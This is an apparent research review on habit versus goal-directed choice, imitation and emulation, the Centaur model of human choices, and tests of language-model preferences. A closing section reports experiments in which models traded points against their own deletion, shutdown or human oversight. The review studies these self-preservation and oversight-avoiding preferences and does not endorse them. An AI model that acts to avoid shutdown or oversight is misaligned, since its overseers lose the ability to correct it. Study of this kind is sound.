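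Before one test, each mouse drank freely for 45 minutes the flavour it usually earned by pressing the lever, which devalued that flavour. Before another, it drank a different flavour, which made it equally full without devaluing the usual one. In each test, the researchers counted lever presses for 10 minutes without reward. They then divided the presses made after the usual flavour by the total from both tests. A mouse that pressed 20 times after its usual flavour and 60 times after the other would score 0.25, and a mouse that ignored the devaluation would score 0.5. Mice trained for two days pressed significantly less when their usual flavour had been devalued, while those trained for seven days showed no reliable difference.

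In the second test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, but any press restarted the clock, so the mice did best by not pressing. Mice with short training pressed less and collected more of the drink, while the overtrained mice kept pressing and went without. This result makes it harder to argue that the overtrained mice had pressed in the first test because they still wanted the drink, since wanting it would have been a reason to stop pressing in the second. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that supports habits, overtrained mice adjusted in both tests.

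### Why people rarely show the same habits

Long training has much less effect on people in such tests. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. In one, 74 students learned to avoid shocks to either wrist by pressing that wrist's foot pedal within 750 milliseconds of a warning. One group practised twice with each warning and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and counted how often they still pressed that wrist's pedal. Another experiment replaced the shocks with loud noise, and a third used a task with rewards. The last two tried to replicate a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, the only one that had produced habits in people through extended training.

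Two later replications of the Tricomi study also found no effect of training length, but most participants kept working for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, even after one day of practice. The researchers concluded that the task created habits almost immediately. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away, and someone who is full may still want a snack for later. In another study, smokers who had smoked until they were satisfied still worked for cigarettes, which they could save.

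To make the devaluation stronger, one experiment replaced snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After one or three days of practice, participants saw a message that one of these items, such as gold, would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 students, 71 pressed the key for the devalued item much less often, and most of the other 36 pressed it somewhat less. Longer practice did not make people more habitual, as 56% cut back sharply after one day of practice and 77% did after three.

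Students who still rated the devalued item favourably also tended to change their behaviour less. The correlation was 0.32, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found 0.20 and 0.28 in the data from the two replications with snacks. Squaring these correlations suggests that the ratings account for only about 4–10% of the differences in behaviour, though the true share could be larger because a single rating is a crude measure. Failed devaluation therefore explains some of the apparent habits, but perhaps not all. The study also had no group that worked for snacks, so the change from food to money may have mattered in other ways.

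The scoring in such studies can also mislead. Some students who never pressed for the devalued item in the final test ended up in the "insensitive" group because they had pressed so rarely before that stopping barely changed their score.

People may also have habits that they override when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants practised responses to signals and then had to change some of those responses. Long practice led to more habitual errors only when people had to answer quickly. A self-paced test may therefore miss a habit that would appear under time pressure.

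### Copying an action or pursuing its goal

Researchers who study social learning in people and animals draw a similar distinction. In *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, Subiaul (2016) defines imitation as faithfully reproducing a demonstrated response, and emulation as bringing about the same result without copying the method. Great apes often reach a demonstrated goal in their own way. When copying a single familiar action, 30-month-old children were almost twice as accurate as apes raised or trained by humans.

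A well-known experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in 2002 seemed to show that infants consider the reason for an action before they copy it. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, either with her hands free or while using them to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. The researchers reasoned that infants saw no point in using their heads if the adult had done so only because her hands were busy. But the experiment included only 27 infants, and all of them, including those who copied the head movement, touched the lamp with their hands.

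Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, proposed that the blanket had distracted the infants. They gave infants five minutes to get used to it before the demonstration. About 70% then copied the head movement even though the adult's hands were occupied, according to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft. If the infants had been reasoning about why she used her head, fewer should have copied her. The original difference is therefore weak evidence that infants had worked out her reasons.

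*Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019) separated the strategies more clearly in adults. Participants watched another player choose between slot machines that paid out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was worth money at any time. The other player knew which one, but the participants had to infer it. Everyone could see each machine's chances of paying out each colour, and one of the three machines was unavailable on each trial. Participants watched on two-thirds of the trials and played for themselves on the rest.

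Suppose a participant has learned that green is valuable. The left-hand machine gives green 75% of the time, the right-hand machine 20% and the middle machine 5%. The other player picks the right-hand machine when the left-hand one is unavailable. On the participant's turn, the left-hand machine is back and the middle one is unavailable. An imitator copies the other player and picks the right-hand machine, while an emulator picks the left-hand one.

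The researchers fitted several models of learning to the choices of most participants, then used the models to predict the choices of the rest. Random guessing would have predicted half of the choices correctly. Each of the two studies had 30 participants.

| Model of how people learn | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Best model with imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
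| Best preregistered model that shifts between them | 76.5% | 74.9% |

The mixture changed with the situation. In the model that shifts between strategies, the average weight on emulation was 0.60 when the machines' payouts differed clearly and the valuable colour changed often. It fell to 0.47 when the payouts were harder to tell apart and the colour was stable, which made the other player's past choices a better guide. The pattern was the same in the second study, with weights of 0.55 and 0.43.

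Brain scans showed activity that rose and fell with the reliability of emulation. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), locates this signal in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (on the lower side of the frontal lobe), the temporoparietal junction (towards the back of the brain) and the rostral cingulate cortex (near the front of the brain's inner surface). A signal for the reliability of imitation appeared in the medial orbitofrontal cortex in the first study but not in the second. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, caution that small brain-imaging studies often miss real effects, so the failed replication does not rule that signal out. The researchers also revised their model so that it copies only the last action and shifts between strategies according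 to the reliability of emulation alone, as described on the NeuroVault data page *Previous action NOT available* (2020).

The participants in this task already wanted money, and they learned from the other player's choices which token would bring it, so emulation did not require them to adopt a new goal. People can also represent a goal they do not share. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, observers tracked what outcomes were worth to the person they were watching, rather than to themselves, which is close to a simulated motive.

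Watching others can change a learner's own values as well. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had people choose repeatedly between two symbols that won or lost points. Between their own turns, they saw which symbol another player chose but not what it earned. When that player was skilled, the best-fitting model treated each observed choice d as if it had been a reward:

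Q(d) ← Q(d) + α[1 − Q(d)].

Q is the value the learner gives the symbol, and α is the weight given to each observation. With α at 0.2, a symbol worth 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one observed choice and to 0.68 after two. Unlike simpler models in which observation influenced only the learner's next choice, this model explained why the effect of a demonstration lasted longer.

The learner in this model learns a value from someone else but attaches it to the symbol rather than to any outcome the symbol leads to. If an experimenter announced that the symbol now lost points, the equation would not lower Q until the learner received feedback. A system could acquire values from human choices in this way and still fail a devaluation test.

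### A devaluation test for an AI system

A devaluation test for a language model could use a simulated workshop with two tools. The tools would have made-up names, so the model could not have learned how to use them from human writing. The "dax" would make red tokens and the "wug" would make blue ones, with each token worth a point. Developers would train one version of the model to collect points for a few sessions and another for thousands, to see whether long training produces habits.

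The model then visits a room with no tools, where tokens lie on the floor and the model loses a point for picking up a red one. Half the copies of the model lose a point for blue tokens instead. A record of the visit stays in the prompt when the model returns to the workshop. Both tools are now available, but no tokens or points appear, and the model's weights stay fixed. To avoid the dax, the model has to combine two facts it learned separately: the dax makes red tokens, and picking up red tokens now loses points.

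The visit serves the same purpose as the rat's taste of the devalued food. An announcement like the one about gold would be quicker, but a language model might treat it as a request to stop using the dax. The model could also take the visit as a hint about what the experimenter wants, though further conditions could help rule this out.

| Change before the test | Model repeats trained choices | Model assumes it should avoid red tokens | Model tracks what red tokens are worth to it |
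|---|---|---|---|
| Red tokens cost the model points | Uses the dax as before | Uses the dax less | Uses the dax less |
| Red tokens cost only another player points | Uses the dax as before | Uses the dax less | Changes little, unless it cares about the other player |
| Red tokens keep their value but arrive whether or not the model uses the dax | Uses the dax as before | Uses the dax as before | Uses the dax less |
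| Red tokens cost the model points, and a new tool also makes them | Has no trained choice to repeat | Avoids the new tool | Avoids the new tool |

Another condition could directly measure how much instructions influence the model's choices. After the visit with the bad outcome, a user asks the model to keep using both tools equally. If the model still avoids the dax, it is not simply doing what it was asked. Compliance would be ambiguous, because a person who dislikes pellets may also fetch some when asked.

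The objection that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raised applies here too, but it is easier to answer because the model can be copied. After the visit, one copy chooses directly between red and blue tokens while an identical copy takes the tool test. If the first copy still picks red, the devaluation has failed and the tool test can't show whether the model acts from habit. Researchers should make this comparison for every run, since an average can hide the failures. They should also check that the model used both tools often before the change, and tell it that it cannot save tokens for later. Running the test with and without written reasoning would help show whether a habit appears only when the model has to act immediately.

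Points matter to this model because developers trained it to collect them. To look for a motive it already has, researchers could let the model exchange tokens for tasks it prefers, and then make the red tokens exchangeable for a task it usually avoids. They would also need to repeat the test while the model writes as different characters. If it avoids the dax only when writing as the helpful assistant, it may be simulating what the assistant wants.

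In their experiment with two "zones," Berg and Kaiser also avoided telling the models what to prefer, but they changed how attractive a place was rather than the value of an outcome the models had learned to produce.

Running the test on simpler reinforcement-learning agents could show whether it works. Mannella and colleagues cite an influential proposal that habits resemble model-free learning and goal-directed actions resemble model-based learning. A simple model-free agent stores how well each action has gone in each situation. It would keep using the dax after the visit, because the visit didn't change its stored value for the dax in the workshop. A model-based agent would switch to the wug, because it predicts the result of each action and evaluates that result when it chooses. Both agents learned from reward, so a language model that failed the test could still have learned its choices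 from their outcomes.

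## Models trained on human choices

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. It was trained only to match participants' responses, so it is an obvious candidate for choice imitation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) reported in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* that Centaur also predicted choices in experiments unlike those it was trained on, and presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Much of the dispute that followed is about what Centaur relies on to make its predictions.

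### How Centaur learned

The training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's session as one long text, with the instructions first and then what the participant saw, chose and received on each trial. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in two gardens. A typical entry describes a leafy tree with few branches and records that the participant rejected it for 0 points, when planting it would have earned 50.

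The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on general text. They left its 70 billion weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to its layers. An adapter changes a layer's output Y to

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

X is the layer's input, W holds the original weights, L₁ and L₂ are the matrices that training adjusts, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. L₁ has 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows, so together they hold about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters increased the number of weights by 0.15%.

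During training, only the participants' responses counted towards the loss. Predicting a foolish choice therefore reduced the loss as much as predicting a sensible one, and the points participants won did not serve as a reward for Centaur. Centaur could still learn to use the points to predict choices, because a participant who has just won 50 points on an option is likely to choose it again. So the training method leaves open whether Centaur only continues patterns of choice or also represents what participants were trying to get.

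Binz and colleagues scored Centaur's predictions by averaging −log p over choices the model had not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always gives two options 50% each scores 0.69. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−0.44) = 64%.

### From new participants to new domains

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur at four distances from its training data. The percentages below are the typical probabilities that correspond to each score.

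| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

For the first test, the researchers trained Centaur on the choices of 90% of the participants and used it to predict the choices of the rest. Centaur beat the specialised models, which psychologists designed for particular kinds of task, in all but one experiment. The method of comparison may explain part of its lead. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, although researchers typically fit such models to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur could use a participant's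 earlier choices to adjust to that person's habits.

The second test changed the story around the two-step task, replacing its spaceships with magic carpets. In the familiar version, participants choose one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. Participants then choose an alien there, who may have treasure. Psychologists use this task to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a ship lands on its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats what worked and takes the same ship again, while a model-based learner plans ahead and takes the other ship, because it usually flies to the planet where the treasure was. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its runs included both patterns and mixtures of the two, as people's do.

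The third test, Maggie's farm, adds a third option to a task in which people repeatedly choose between two uncertain rewards. Psych-101 includes tasks with two options and tasks with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, probably because its parameters came from the two-option task.

The last test used logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained no experiments on logic. Centaur scored better than Llama but still poorly in absolute terms. Such questions normally have five answer choices, and giving each equal probability would score ln 5 = 1.61. This comparison is rough because the records may also include responses with more possible values, such as participants' estimates of their own scores.

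Binz and colleagues added six more experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted clearly better than Llama in five of them. In the sixth, a long sequential task, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Llama's training text may have covered experiments that are not in Psych-101. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Meta has not disclosed exactly what that text contained. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that Llama had memorised the Psych-101 prompts and found none, but a model can learn the usual result of a famous experiment without being trained on a transcript of it.

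Later studies have had mixed results on how far such training generalises. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants. On tasks outside Centaur's training data, Centaur predicted people better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. All fourteen predicted new participants better than the best model without such training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Eight models that were similar enough to compare directly scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on new participants and between 0.79 and 1.03 on new experiments. A good score on new participants is therefore a poor guide to how well a model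 will do in a new experiment.

### Careless answers and weak preferences

Models can also fail on familiar kinds of choice when people make them under different conditions. Psych-101 includes choices13k, a large online collection of choices between gambles. According to Oh and Gobet, a network trained on about 13,000 such problems captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared these data with choices from a laboratory study and found that networks trained on one set transferred poorly to the other.

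One difference appeared when the first gamble was better than the second whatever a person's taste for risk. Online participants' choices were closer to 50–50 than theory predicts, which suggested that they were answering more noisily. Thomas and colleagues added this kind of noise to a network trained on the laboratory data, and it then predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them.

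Noisier answers can look like weaker preferences, as with the distracted juice drinker. The online data used to train a network contain no direct evidence of whether people had weaker preferences or answered less carefully. Some of the network's failures on new data may therefore reflect a change in noise, even when people's motives are the same.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

A person's earlier choices can help predict the next one, since someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row will often press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested how much Centaur relied on such patterns by leaving either the task information or the participant's earlier choices out of its input. Centaur still beat specialised models on some experiments without any description of the task, and it did worse than those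 models on others without the earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues found a similar dependence on earlier choices in the choices13k dataset. With a participant's earlier choices in the prompt, Centaur predicted responses better than the estimated limit for any model using only the gamble. When it predicted each response separately, it only matched the specialised models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one condition they removed the instructions, in another they removed everything except the sequence of choices, and in a third they replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J, whatever came before or after.

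| Change to the prompt | Tasks on which Centaur still beat the specialised model |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions replaced by "always J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices left | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The results with only choices left in the prompt show that sequences of choices can carry a lot of information. The "always J" condition is weaker evidence, because the text after the order to press J still described a participant who often pressed other keys. A person predicting that participant's choices would soon decide the participant was ignoring the order. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original prompts than with any altered version, so it was using some of what the originals contained.

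Centaur's creators did not respond when Live Science asked them about these results for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their 2026 paper does not discuss the altered prompts, but it reports that Centaur improved on new tasks, which is evidence against the idea that it had only memorised its training data. The article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who said that a test of four tasks does not refute the wider programme but does "shift the burden of proof".

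Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of the test with eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − L′)/(ln k − L).

Here k is the number of options, L is the score with the full prompt and L′ is the score with the altered one. R is 1 if the change makes no difference and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Without the instructions, R was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and received with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", R fell to −0.12. When the prompt contained little but the earlier choices, R was −0.26.

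For these models, earlier choices were not enough on average. But the drop probably exaggerates how much they relied on the missing details. A model that only lacked information could score about 0 by guessing. A negative score means it made confident but wrong predictions, perhaps because it had never seen such vague prompts. Oh and Gobet also tested only models with at most 14 billion weights, so Centaur itself may rely more on sequences of earlier choices.

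A model that uses the points participants received does more than imitate choices, but it may still capture very little about what people want. A rule such as "people repeat a choice after the word 'points'" would pass a test of whether the model uses points, yet it would keep predicting repetition even if points became undesirable.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than producing a whole session, because the person's real choices correct the model after each trial. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the 50th trial, when the other becomes better. Suppose a participant switches once in 100 trials. A model that always gives a 98% chance of repeating the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 later choices. Its average negative log-likelihood will be about 0.06,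 which corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for each real choice, even though the model ignores rewards. If the same model plays by itself, it will switch about once every 50 trials, regardless of which option pays off more often.

They then let Centaur play, adding its own choices and the resulting rewards to the prompt. After the reversal, it switched less reliably than the simple learning model that had generated the comparison data. In some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. A version of Llama not trained on Psych-101 predicted the comparison data less well but reversed its choices more convincingly.

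The second task tested whether players explore more when they have more choices left. People tend to try the less certain option when they have six choices ahead, since they can use what they learn, but not when they have only one. Centaur predicted people's choices well but did not show this difference when it played. Binz and colleagues had reported better results from a similar simulation, in which Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two studies measured different things, and a player can earn a human-like average without adjusting to the number of choices left, but their findings on exploration still disagree.

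The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Players must discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. Centaur was more likely than people to keep using the old rule and to abandon the correct one.

A system with its own motive for reward should eventually leave an option that no longer gives rewards, provided it can learn that the option has changed. In some runs Centaur did not, which is evidence against such a motive, though not strong evidence. Centaur was trained on people's choices and never on its own, so repeating a choice early on could lead it to predict more repetition, and small errors could build up.

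Other critics object that Centaur has abilities people lack. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing imposes the basic limits of a human mind on the model. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and gives reaction times no person could match. These are good reasons to doubt that Centaur works like a human mind, but they have little bearing on motive, because a person with a perfect memory could still want what other people want.

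### Response times and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with measurements it had not been trained to predict. People usually take longer to respond when they are less certain what to choose. Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, together with differences between participants and experiments, accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times. The figure was 75% using Llama's uncertainty and 77% using that of the specialised models. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that this result adds little, because the uncertainty comes entirely from Centaur's choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices well will therefore tend to predict response times well too, whatever process it uses.

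The comparison with brains used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scans came from an earlier study in which 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the text of each session and recorded its residual stream before every choice and after every result. For each participant and brain region, they fitted a linear model on two blocks of scans to predict brain activity from these recordings, then tested it on a third block.

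Predictions from Centaur correlated better with measured brain activity than predictions from Llama did at every layer compared. Both models predicted that activity much better than the internal variables of a conventional cognitive model did. Training on choices had therefore made Centaur's internal activity more informative about the brain.

That information may have little to do with motives. The most accurate predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed buttons with their right hands. As Binz and colleagues suggest, Centaur may have done well there because it was good at predicting which button people would press. It also did better than Llama in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, where the earlier study had found activity related to reward. But Centaur's input text included whether the participant had found treasure.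 Internal activity that only encoded this would also correlate with a brain's response to reward, even if treasure had no value for Centaur.

A second analysis checked whether training on experiments had weakened Llama's match with brain activity, using scans of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's correlations were higher than Llama's by 0.007 when pooled across layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but no single layer showed a significant difference. The training evidently did not weaken the match here, but the improvement is too small to support many other conclusions.

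Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that models without Centaur's training could do as well. They gave several general-purpose models a file about the rewards in the two-step task. The best model scored 0.54 on choices, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But when the researchers removed information about the current trial's reward from the file, that model's score rose to 0.67, barely better than guessing. The original file had apparently given the models information that participants did not have when they chose.

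They also asked the models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, gave an example of such a pattern in the prompt, and reported that this could produce high similarity to human scans. A model could score well by repeating which regions are usually more active, without predicting how any region's activity changes from one trial to the next. Binz and colleagues tested predictions of those changes, so this is a useful warning about similarity scores in general but leaves the Centaur result largely intact. Like a successful probe, though, that result cannot show whether the information in Centaur's activity guides its choices.

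### Which tests bear on motive

The four tests of generalisation changed the people, the story, the number of options and the subject matter, but none changed the value of a reward. For example, treasure was equally valuable whether the story involved a carpet or a spaceship. A model could pass these tests by identifying the task and reproducing people's usual behaviour in it.

| What changes | Example | What success would show |
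|---|---|---|
| Participants | New people play the spaceship game | The model has learned how people behave in this experiment |
| Cover story | Carpets replace spaceships | It recognises the same task in different words |
| Task structure | A third option appears | It can apply what it learned to a new set of options |
| Domain | Logic questions replace games | It has broader knowledge of how people answer |
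| Value of the outcome | Treasure now costs the finder money | It uses what the outcome is worth to the chooser |
| Effect of the action | Each ship now usually flies to the other planet | It connects actions to the outcomes the chooser wants |

The first four tests mainly test task understanding. A new domain can also give evidence about motive if it makes people weigh familiar goals against each other in unfamiliar ways, as some moral dilemmas do. The last two tests give the most direct evidence about motive, provided the model learns of the change from a description and must choose before it sees any results. The reversal task does not meet this condition, because the player sees a reward after each choice and could adjust in response, as a rat does when it stops pressing a lever after several disappointing results.

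A devaluation test for Centaur could use the carpet game. After 100 ordinary trials, researchers would add an announcement to the text that every treasure now costs the participant a dollar, and Centaur would predict the next choice. Unlike in the "always J" test, no later choices would contradict the announcement. Researchers would give real participants the same announcement, since some would probably misread it or continue out of habit. If Centaur predicted the change as well as it predicts ordinary choices, it would have to be using something beyond the participant's earlier trials.

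Even this would show only that Centaur could represent what a participant wanted, which is a simulated motive. A further test could describe one participant who is paid to find treasure and another who is paid to avoid it. If Centaur predicted both equally well, the experiment would give no reason to think that Centaur itself favoured treasure. If it kept predicting that both would seek treasure, that might look like a motive of its own, but it could also be a bias from training data in which nearly everyone tries to win. There is already a hint of such a bias in a set of economic games, where Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but artificial players with similar statistics only 35% of the time. Human participants had shown the same pattern.

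People's motives also carry over from one task to another. Someone who dislikes risk in a card game may also avoid it when investing, so a model that represents this dislike should predict choices in the second task from choices in the first. Psych-101 cannot be used to test this because it does not follow the same person across experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) adapts the method to data that do, with a model that uses a person's choices in one task to predict their choices in another. Descriptions of people seem to be a poor substitute for their choices. When Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's age, nationality, education and other details, predictions for individuals barely changed, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

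## How language models respond to new incentives

An incentive links an action to an outcome that the action would not otherwise cause, such as a donation to charity if a model writes a good essay. If the model has a motive, it should act differently when the outcome is one it favours. Researchers therefore first measure which outcomes a model favours, usually by having it choose between pairs of them.

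### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or seeing global poverty fall by 10%. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers presented pairs in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

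They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a quantity that varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, which is 50% at z = 0 and approaches 100% as z grows. The formula behaves much like the logit rule, but it allows some outcomes to vary more in utility than others.

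Suppose a model chooses a fall in poverty over a parrot 93% of the time, and the parrot over a horse 69% of the time. If each option's utility has a variance of 0.5, the square root of the two variances' sum is 1. Utilities of 2 for the fall in poverty, 0.5 for the parrot and 0 for the horse fit both results, since Φ(1.5) is 93% and Φ(0.5) is 69%. They also predict that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the horse 98% of the time, since Φ(2) is 98%. Researchers can test such predictions on pairs they left out of the fit.

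The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with about 25% for random choices. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training text. If so, the models inherited these preferences or learned to imitate them. Few people would endorse some of the results. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

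The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict open-ended answers too, not only choices between "A" and "B", but the models were still only stating preferences, and their answers had no consequences for them.

### Points against pain

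Animal researchers often study motives by making an animal give up one thing for another. Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells. On average, the crabs abandoned a good shell at 17.7 volts and a poor one at 15 volts. This difference suggests that they weighed the shock against the quality of the shell instead of fleeing by reflex.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this method for nine language models. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Its stated goal is to get as many points as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings a moment of pain, and in the other, picking 2 also brings a moment of pleasure. The prompt gives the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for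 pleasure. Each model played 50 times at each level. When the game involved no pain or pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time.

Four models switched, meaning that they mostly took the points at low intensities and mostly gave them up at higher ones.

| Stated consequence | Models that switched |
|---|---|
| Pain, in numbers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Command R+ |
| Pain, in words | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+ |
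| Pleasure, in numbers | GPT-4o, Command R+ |
| Pleasure, in words | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command R+ |

Some models switched sharply from taking points to avoiding pain. On the numbered pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fitted chance of taking the points fell from 94% one level below its switching point to 6% one level above it. GPT-4o's fell from 83% to 17%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level, and GPT-4o mini did so from level 3 upwards. Keeling and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless had taught some of them to avoid any mention of pain, however slight.

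The crab experiment varied both the shock and the shell, but the points in this game never changed. A model that followed a fixed rule, such as "avoid pain above level 5", would switch as cleanly as one that weighed pain against points. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter could make the third option worth 300 points. A model that weighs pain against points should then accept more pain, as the crabs accepted more voltage for a better shell.

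The words in the prompt may also lead a model to repeat a pattern it has learned from text. People in books and conversations put up with mild pain and avoid severe pain, and a model could copy this without caring about either. Some answers suggest that models reacted to single words. Command R+ usually gave up a point for "extremely mild" pleasure but not for "mild" pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of cases when the pain was "extremely intense", but rarely when it was "excruciating".

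Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behaviour, but leave open whether those representations motivate the model itself or only help it to mimic people. Researchers have since studied this question by examining models' internal workings as they play.

### The same game without pain

Mikaelson and colleagues replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes specific to AI, partly to avoid cues from familiar words. They also added a level 0, at which the outcome would not happen. The table gives the levels at which three models became more likely to give up the points than to take them.

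| Stated cost of taking 3 points | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3.89 | 4.50 | 1.05 |
| Shutdown | Below 0 | 2.99 | 0.49 |
| Less computing capacity | 2.27 | 1.42 | 6.58 |
| Restricted capabilities | 6.30 | 4.58 | 5.15 |
| Human oversight | 7.34 | 3.83 | 8.45 |

The results at level 0 show that word cues can matter even here. The curve fitted to GPT-4o's choices puts its chance of taking the points at only about 10% when the prompt mentioned shutdown but set the level to 0. The figure is almost the same for free time, so GPT-4o usually gave up a point for no free time at all. Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, responded to almost nothing except deletion, taking the points when the level was 0 and never at any higher level.

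The finding that only 5 of 48 combinations of model and outcome were coherent depends on strict criteria. A combination could count as coherent only if the share of points-maximising choices never moved the wrong way from one level to the next. With 50 answers per level, one stray answer could break this rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as restrictions on its capabilities increased, yet its tradeoff counted as "weak" because the change was not perfectly steady. But 26 of the 48 combinations showed no tradeoff at all, and looser criteria would do little to change that.

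A model might also avoid deletion just to collect more points later. When Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that they were in the final round, the models' choices changed in ways that did not fit that explanation well. But the deletion was hypothetical, as the pain had been, and the game measured only which digit the models chose.

### Doing the chosen task

A choice has a real consequence if the model must then do what it chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 10 temperatures or 20. Half the job types were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, like inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative jobs had outputs of equal length, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for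 the tedious jobs. The difference was larger in more capable models.

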